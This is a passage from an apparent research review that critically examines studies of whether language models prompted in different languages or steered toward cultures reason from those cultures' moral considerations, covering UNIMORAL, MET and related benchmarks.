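The other explanation is that models learn from text in which people often describe how one ought to behave, for example by being gracious in success and keeping one's temper. A model that learned these ideals would portray white Americans as warmer than they say they are, and training it on more text of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly suggest that models may confuse how much European Americans value connection with how strongly they express it.

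The existing results fit both explanations. Models from different companies would make similar mistakes if they were trained on much the same web text, or if their developers trained them to be similar kinds of assistant. The narrow range of answers fits assistant training somewhat better, since Sorensen and colleagues found that tuning moved models' answers further from the spread of human answers. That finding doesn't explain why the answers cluster around warm emotions.

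The most direct test would compare the same model before and after tuning. An untuned model might not follow the survey's instructions, but it could continue a white American's account of passing an exam. Researchers could then compare the probabilities of "I felt proud" and "I felt close to my family", as Havaldar and colleagues did for pride and shame. If the preference for warmth appeared only after tuning, assistant training would be the likely cause. If the untuned model already had it, the likely cause would be the text that model was trained on. If that text is public, researchers could also count how often white Americans in it express each emotion after a success.

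The answer would affect how developers try to fix the problem. If tuning is the cause, the model may still contain a more accurate picture of white Americans, which a different prompt or activation steering might bring out. If the training text is the cause, developers would probably need to collect new first-hand accounts of how people react.

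## Do models steered by language or culture reason from that culture's moral considerations?

There is little evidence so far that steered models reason from a culture's own moral considerations. When researchers ask a moral question in another language, a model's verdict often changes, but the kinds of reasons it gives seem to stay much the same and don't clearly match those that speakers of the language give. However, most researchers have either supplied a list of considerations in advance or sorted explanations into broad ethical theories, and both methods can miss what people and models treat as morally relevant.

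### Eight factors in six languages

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) introduced UNIMORAL, a collection of dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Kumar and Jurgens started with 16 dilemmas from psychological tests, such as whether a man should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and listed nine factors that can influence a moral decision. A language model wrote a new dilemma in English for each pairing of a dilemma with a factor, which gave 144. The researchers added 200 more from Reddit. A translation program then produced the versions in the other five languages, and people checked them.

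Three speakers of each language answered each of 194 dilemmas in detail. They chose between two actions and explained their choice in their own words. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much their decision depended on emotions, morality, culture, responsibilities, relationships, laws, politeness and sacred values. (The researchers had merged laws and rules after a pilot study.)

Morality was the most influential factor in all six languages. Sacred values mattered more to Arabic and Hindi speakers than to the others, and politeness mattered more to Chinese speakers. These differences are plausible, but they come from ratings, which are only indirect evidence of what people notice.

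People got hints about what mattered from the descriptions of the two actions as well as from the list of factors. In one dilemma, a police officer called Kevin has orders to arrest his cousin on circumstantial evidence. One option is to make the arrest, "potentially sacrificing family ties". The other is to keep investigating, at the risk that the real culprit will claim more victims and the public will lose trust in the police. The model that wrote these options had instructions to mention the possible downsides of each.

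The factors are also broad, so a guest at the dinner who disapproves of the accountant because his uncle was embarrassed could attribute the disapproval to morality, emotions, relationships or politeness. Speakers of different languages may divide these categories differently, as Buchtel and colleagues' work on the Chinese word for "immoral" suggests. Some of the differences in the ratings could therefore come from vocabulary.

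### Predicting what influenced someone

Kumar and Jurgens then tested whether three small models could predict which factor had influenced a person most. Each model received the dilemma, the action the person had chosen and the list of factors. It also received one kind of information about the person: a self-description, a ranking of their moral values, their scores on Hofstede's survey of cultural values, or the main factor behind one of their other decisions.

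The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the six languages.

| Information about the person | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 28.6 | 33.6 | 25.8 |
| Moral values | 28.0 | 27.3 | 24.8 |
| Cultural values | 26.0 | 11.3 | 22.4 |
| Another decision | 29.0 | 26.7 | 26.2 |

A random guess among the eight factors would be right about one time in eight, and most of these scores are better than that. But a model could also beat chance by often answering "morality", the most influential factor everywhere. Kumar and Jurgens didn't test the models without any information about the person, so we can't tell whether, or how much, the profiles helped.

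Cultural values were the least useful information for all three models. One reason may be that Hofstede designed his survey to compare societies, and a person's score on a scale such as individualism may have little to do with why they would or wouldn't arrest a cousin. A self-description can include details that matter more, such as a job or a religion.

The models also did noticeably better on dilemmas adapted from psychological tests than on those from Reddit. Kumar and Jurgens suggest that the psychological dilemmas contain clearer cues, while the Reddit ones are noisier and leave more unsaid. That fits Kilov and colleagues' criticism of tidy vignettes, and it means the scores probably overstate how well these models would handle an ordinary account of a family dinner.

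All three models are small and several generations old, so newer ones might predict people's ratings better. But they would still be choosing from a list, already knowing what the person decided.

### Different verdicts, similar reasons

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined whether the language of a question changes a model's reasons as well as its verdict. For the 2026 revision, they tested 13 open-weight models in UNIMORAL's six languages, using moral questions from UNIMORAL and three other collections, two originally in English and one in Chinese. The instructions were in the same language as the question and never named a culture.

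Models' agreement with speakers' moral choices varied widely by language. In UNIMORAL, a model's answer counted as correct if it matched the choice of most speakers of the language being tested. The average F1 score, out of 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese collection, the models did best in Russian rather than Chinese.

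According to Kumar and Jurgens, the dilemmas in UNIMORAL were originally in English, and only the human answers are native to each language. Awkward translations could therefore have lowered the scores in some languages. Farid and colleagues argue that translation can't explain the results, but their argument assumes that the dilemmas are native too.

The Hindi score probably doesn't measure a cultural difference. Overall, people's choices in UNIMORAL split almost evenly between the two options. On an even split, random guessing would score about 0.5, and a model that always picked the same option would score about 0.33. A score of 0.32 suggests that many of the models gave one answer repeatedly or failed to give a usable one.

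To study the reasons, the researchers took explanations from Qwen3.5 27B, the model with the best average score. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated how much each of ten ethical theories had influenced each explanation. Utilitarianism, which judges an action by its effects on overall well-being, ranked first in every language except Hindi, with between 38% and 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology, which judges an action by moral duties and rules, ranked first with 38%. Explanations that appealed to divine commands made up 3% or less in every language.

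These results don't match speakers' own accounts very well. Kumar and Jurgens asked people how far their chosen actions reflected four ethical principles. All six groups rated good character highly. Arabic and Hindi speakers also emphasised rights, while Russian speakers leaned towards duty and Spanish speakers towards the good of the majority. Qwen's emphasis on consequences fits the Spanish speakers' answers but not the Russian or Arabic speakers', and its emphasis on duty in Hindi doesn't fit Hindi speakers' emphasis on rights.

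This comparison is rough because Qwen's explanations covered many other questions and the second model used ten categories instead of four. But it doesn't support the idea that asking a model questions in a language makes it reason the way that language's speakers do.

### How similar are the reasons?

The similarity between languages may be partly due to the instructions, because several tasks told the model which ethical theory to use. For example, one Hindi prompt told it to act as an expert in utilitarian ethics and decide which of two actions was better for overall well-being. Other prompts explained deontology or virtue ethics before asking for a verdict. A model that follows such instructions will reason in much the same way in every language, regardless of how it would have reasoned without them.

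The instructions don't explain why Hindi was different, since it had the same mix of tasks. But the ratings were less reliable in Hindi. An expert checked 20 explanations each in English and Hindi, and the second model's scores for the theories differed from the expert's by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. Nobody checked the other four languages this way.

A more basic limitation is that the labels record which moral theory an explanation fits, not which facts it picks out. Suppose one explanation is that the accountant was wrong because he hurt his uncle, and another is that he was right because the cousin needs the money. Both could be labeled utilitarian because both weigh consequences. Qwen's explanations could therefore differ more between languages than the labels show.

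In an example from the paper, someone who usually exercises with a trainer has stopped because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model had to decide whether this was a reasonable explanation. It answered yes in Chinese, mentioning the need for rest, and yes in Spanish, because the cause was outside the person's control. In Russian and Arabic, its answers focused on whether the trainer was still effective, but it accepted the explanation in Russian and rejected it in Arabic.

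So a model can pick out different facts in different languages and reach the same verdict, or focus on the same fact and reach opposite verdicts. But the example is no evidence that Arabic speakers are more likely than Chinese speakers to think about a trainer's effectiveness. The variation could easily be random, and repeating the question several times in each language would show whether it is.

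Farid and colleagues also measured moral language with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Kilov and colleagues used to filter their cases. Qwen's explanations contained fairly steady amounts of moral vocabulary in English and Chinese, and less in Hindi. In Russian, the amount fell towards the end of an explanation.

The dictionary exists only in English, so the researchers translated it by machine and had native speakers check doubtful words. They then translated the words back and compared them with the originals. The average similarity ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic, where 1 means identical in meaning. A low count in another language may therefore mean that the translated dictionary missed some of that language's moral words. A list that began with English speakers' associations could easily lack a Hindi expression for slighting an elder.

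### Links to speakers' values

Farid and colleagues also tested whether the models' verdicts were related to the values of real speakers, using UNIMORAL's record of how strongly each participant endorses the moral foundations. For each language, they checked whether the foundation scores of the people who had answered a dilemma predicted which action the models chose.

The paper describes only four significant links among the 30 combinations of language and moral foundation. Fairness had a negative link in English and a positive one in Spanish. In Russian, authority had a negative link and sanctity had a positive one. There were none in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With 30 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one or two links by chance.

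This test is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the models don't adapt to the values of a linguistic community, though the conclusion may be true. The foundation scores for a dilemma describe the three people who answered it, and the models had no information about them. If three unusually traditional Hindi speakers answered the dilemma about Kevin, even a model that perfectly represented Hindi speakers in general shouldn't be expected to choose differently. A better test would compare how often the models and the speakers chose the action that put, for example, authority ahead of care.

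### Where the shared reasoning might come from

If models reason alike in every language, they may have learned to do so mainly from English text. Farid and colleagues investigated this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. They used a program to search the data for passages that matched the model's explanations word for word.

Such matches made up only about 3% of the English explanations, and the rates for the other languages were similarly low. When a match came from a web page, the page was usually in the same language as the explanation (97% of the time for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). Many of these pages came from the corresponding part of the world. The researchers infer that the model reached similar moral ideas from different, often local, sources.

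The low rate of matches is fairly good evidence that the model wasn't just copying. The inference about local sources is less secure, because a word-for-word search for a Chinese phrase will find mostly Chinese pages even if the model learned the idea from English ones. Farid and colleagues also caution that a match doesn't show that a page caused a judgement. They studied the sources of OLMo's explanations but the ethical theories in Qwen's, so each result may not hold for the other model.

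### Chinese policy in DeepSeek's answers

Some models bring in different considerations when the language changes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On moral and cultural questions, the model reasoned for longer in English than in Chinese. In Chinese, it expressed more collective values and sometimes based its answer on Chinese policy, even though the question never mentioned China.

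This comes closer to a change in what the model picks out, since a policy is a specific consideration that wasn't in the question. One explanation is that the model treats a question in Chinese as coming from someone who lives in China, where Chinese policy would be relevant. That is often reasonable, but it would be wrong for someone in Taiwan or Singapore.

But official policy differs from ordinary moral concern. Few guests at a family dinner in Shanghai would think of government policy when the accountant corrected his uncle. Chinese training text may contain a lot of official language, and developers in China must also train their models to handle political subjects acceptably. Either could make a model refer to policy more often than Chinese people do.

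*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) points towards the second of these explanations. It compared DeepSeek with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. The models rated how acceptable various actions were, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable.

| Dilemmas | DeepSeek | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| About institutions, in Mandarin | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| About institutions, in English | 2.71 | 2.94 |
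| Between individuals, in Mandarin | 2.12 | 1.79 |

DeepSeek was stricter than the others about institutions, especially in Mandarin, but more lenient about personal conflicts. If it had learned to be stricter in general from Chinese text, it should have been stricter about both, so the paper attributes the pattern to content moderation in the model's Mandarin training.

In a second study, with different dilemmas and model versions, DeepSeek was again stricter about institutions in Mandarin, but its leniency about personal conflicts almost disappeared. That weakens the case for content moderation as the explanation, which depends on the contrast between institutional and personal dilemmas. The models gave ratings without reasons, so the results can't show whether DeepSeek's ratings in Mandarin reflected different moral considerations.

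### Choosing grounds before reasoning

A researcher can have the model choose moral considerations explicitly, rather than rely on a language to bring out suitable ones. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) drew up 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning with help from co-author Peter Railton, a moral philosopher. These include ethical theories (such as deontology and care ethics), sources of authority (such as institutions or relationships) and ways of thinking (such as listing everyone a decision affects).

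Their method works in three stages:

1. The model reads a situation and the descriptions of all 37 grounds, and selects the most relevant ones.
2. It reasons from the selected grounds in the user's language and gives a verdict.
3. For training, the model does this for thousands of synthetic dilemmas. A program keeps the reasoning that led to the correct answer, and the researchers fine-tune the model on it.

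The researchers developed MET-D, the version with training, because models often ignored the grounds they had selected. In one case, a fire chief in Oregon thought he and his firefighters could take home the wood from some trees they had cut down. The model was asked whether a certain person would find it acceptable to punish him. It selected ten grounds but explicitly used only two, both of which favoured upholding official standards.

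The correct answers come from a description of the person. The person in this case cares deeply about ethical conduct in public service but also about forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous", not "yes" or "no". Setting the answers this way lets a program check the model's responses without asking anyone for a judgement. It also means the model learns to apply priorities that the description already states.

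Lee and colleagues tested the method on MCLASH, a set of 1,852 situations in Chinese, English, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. They built it from an English collection by having a language model adapt names, companies and customs to each culture. For example, Amazon might become the Korean company Naver. Native speakers then corrected the results. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Selecting grounds | Selecting grounds, after training |
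|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 57.1 | 64.8 |

Selecting grounds barely helped the two Qwen models and made Gemma worse. With training, all three improved by three to four points, but part of that gain didn't depend on the grounds. The trained Qwen3 4B scored 61.4 when it answered without grounds, so the grounds added only about 1.4 points.

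### Selecting and using are different skills

Selecting the grounds is the stage closest to noticing, because the model has to decide what is relevant before it weighs anything. For Korean, Hindi and Malay, the grounds the model selected led to an average score about two points higher than grounds picked at random.

The choices weren't very stable either. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two selections agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. Kappa was 0.468 between repeated selections by the same model and 0.259 between different models.

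Suppose each selection contains ten of the 37 grounds. Two random selections would share between two and three grounds on average. A kappa of 0.468 corresponds to about six shared grounds, and 0.259 to between four and five. So if a developer replaced one model with another, about half of the selected grounds would change for the same situation and language.

Lee and colleagues consider this reasonable agreement for an ambiguous task. People would presumably disagree too, and a model that varied as much as a population does would be useful. But nobody asked people to select grounds, so we don't know whether the model's variation resembles theirs.

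After training, the model used more of the selected grounds. Annotators checked 20 examples per language and found that the share of grounds used rose from 52% to 61% in English, from 32% to 37% in Chinese and from 42% to 52% in Hindi. The researchers point out that mentioning more grounds doesn't mean the model weighs them against each other, and in some cases it didn't.

Training didn't improve the model's selection of grounds. The trained Qwen3 4B scored 61.9 when it both selected the grounds and reasoned from them, and 62.8 when it reasoned from grounds the original model had selected. This is understandable, since the researchers aimed the training at the reasoning stage and rewarded correct verdicts. But it suggests that a model can get better at reasoning from considerations without getting better at finding them.

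Even a model that always selected the right ground could fail to notice what matters in a situation. If it selects "relation-based authority" for the dinner, it has chosen a type of argument, but it may still overlook that a younger man corrected an older one. A ground that requires the model to list everyone affected might help more, because it would give the model a reason to consider the guests.

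### Do the helpful grounds reflect culture?

Lee and colleagues found that the grounds associated with better scores varied by language, and they attribute the differences to culture. In English, the largest gains came with assigning probabilities to moral theories (9.6 points) and reasoning from first principles (9.0), which they link to Enlightenment rationalism. In Spanish, the largest gain came with relation-based authority (11.8), which they link to the importance of family in Latin American cultures. Scores in Korean and Chinese improved with contractarianism, which they link to Confucian ideas about mutual obligation.

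These explanations are too easy to fit to the results. Contractarianism has a long history in Western philosophy, and the description given to the model asks whether an action could be justified to everyone affected "under fair conditions of agreement". The description doesn't mention family roles, seniority or any other Confucian theme. If contractarianism had produced the largest gain in English, connecting it with Hobbes and Locke would have been just as easy.

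The researchers calculated the gain for each ground by taking the cases in which the model had selected it and comparing the scores with and without grounds in the prompt. Since the model usually selected several grounds together, a gain can't be credited to one of them with confidence. And with 37 grounds and six languages, there were over 200 comparisons, so some of the largest gains will be partly due to chance.

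The most serious problem is that a model can answer correctly without reasoning from a culture's own moral considerations. The instructions for adapting MCLASH required each version to preserve the values at stake in the original. The Korean version therefore gives the character a Korean name and setting but keeps the same conflict of values, and the correct answer still follows from the character's stated priorities. If contractarianism raises the Korean score, it helps the model apply those priorities in Korean, but that doesn't show that Koreans would think of fair agreement in that situation.

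The process also removed some situations that didn't suit a culture, leaving 264 in Chinese compared with 345 in English. It didn't add any that originated in that culture, so the set couldn't include a dilemma that makes sense only in Korea, for example.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues also counts against the cultural explanation. They trained Qwen3 4B on one language at a time and tested it on all six. If the training taught culturally specific ways of reasoning, training on Chinese should have improved the Korean score, and vice versa. Training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Training on either Korean or Hindi, which have similar word order, raised the other's score by 2.1 points. The researchers conclude that similarity between languages mattered more than similarity between cultures.

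In a fairer test, researchers would write down beforehand which grounds they expected to help in each language. They could also ask Koreans to choose grounds for the same situations and check whether the model's choices matched theirs more closely in Korean than in English.

MET-D did make the models' reasoning easier for users to check. Without special instructions, the original Qwen3 4B wrote 31% of its reasoning in the user's language, averaged over the five languages other than English. MET-D, which starts the reasoning with a word in that language, raised this to 93%. The starting word alone raised it to 92% in the original model, but that model's F1 score fell by 2.2 points, so a model can evidently switch to the user's language without reasoning any better about situations from the user's culture.

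### What explanations reveal

All of this assumes that a model's explanation is related to how it reached its verdict. Shaw and colleagues' experiments with distracting stories showed that this connection is often uncertain. Qwen3 4B selected ten grounds for the fire chief's case but wrote about two, and we can't tell from the text whether the other eight influenced its answer.

A language model produces each word on the basis of the words before it, so its stated reasoning can affect its verdict only if it writes the reasoning first. Farid and colleagues had their models write step-by-step thoughts, then a decision, then a short summary of the reasons. They analysed the thoughts and the summary together, so their results include text that couldn't have affected the decision.

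Even the reasoning a model writes before its answer may not reliably show how it reached that answer. Marjanović and colleagues, who had access to DeepSeek-R1's full chains of thought, warn against assuming that these chains resemble human thinking and say that more faithful reasoning is still needed.

People's explanations have similar weaknesses. UNIMORAL's participants rated the factors after choosing an action, and some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. An Arabic speaker who gives sacred values a 5 may sincerely but mistakenly believe that those values decided the choice.

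This uncertainty matters less for some purposes than for others. If the accountant asks a chatbot for advice and it never mentions the guests, he won't be reminded of them, whatever happened inside the model. A researcher who wants to know whether people and models bring up the same things can compare what they write. But to claim that the guests affected the model's verdict, she would need a test like Sauter and Schirmer's.

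### The comparison these studies leave out

None of these studies compares the features that people in a culture mention freely with those that a model mentions when steered towards that culture. This comparison would be the most direct test of whether steering reproduces what people in that culture notice.

UNIMORAL contains some of the material needed to answer this question, because participants explained their choices and the likely consequences in their own words. Kumar and Jurgens used the consequences to test how well models predict what would follow from a chosen action. In one dilemma, a teacher reports a student who has plagiarised part of a thesis and is the only carer for a disabled relative. The participant wrote only that the student could be harmed. Llama's answer mentioned academic penalties, the student's job prospects and the relative.

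Kumar and Jurgens scored each prediction by its similarity to the closest human answer. A model could therefore score well by matching one participant every time, even if the other two mentioned something else.

UNIMORAL's explanations would also be hard to use to test what people notice. The participants had already read two actions that spelled out what was at stake, and only three people answered each dilemma in each language. If 30% of Hindi speakers would mention a feature, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of the three would. With 100 people, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, small enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the two imaginary towns.

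A better study would therefore collect open-ended answers from more people about fewer situations, and have local people write the situations. The same model could then respond in the local language with no culture named, with the culture named, and after fine-tuning on separate local accounts. Asking all three versions what stood out at the dinner would show whether naming the culture or fine-tuning on local accounts brought the model's answers closer to the townspeople's than changing the language alone did.
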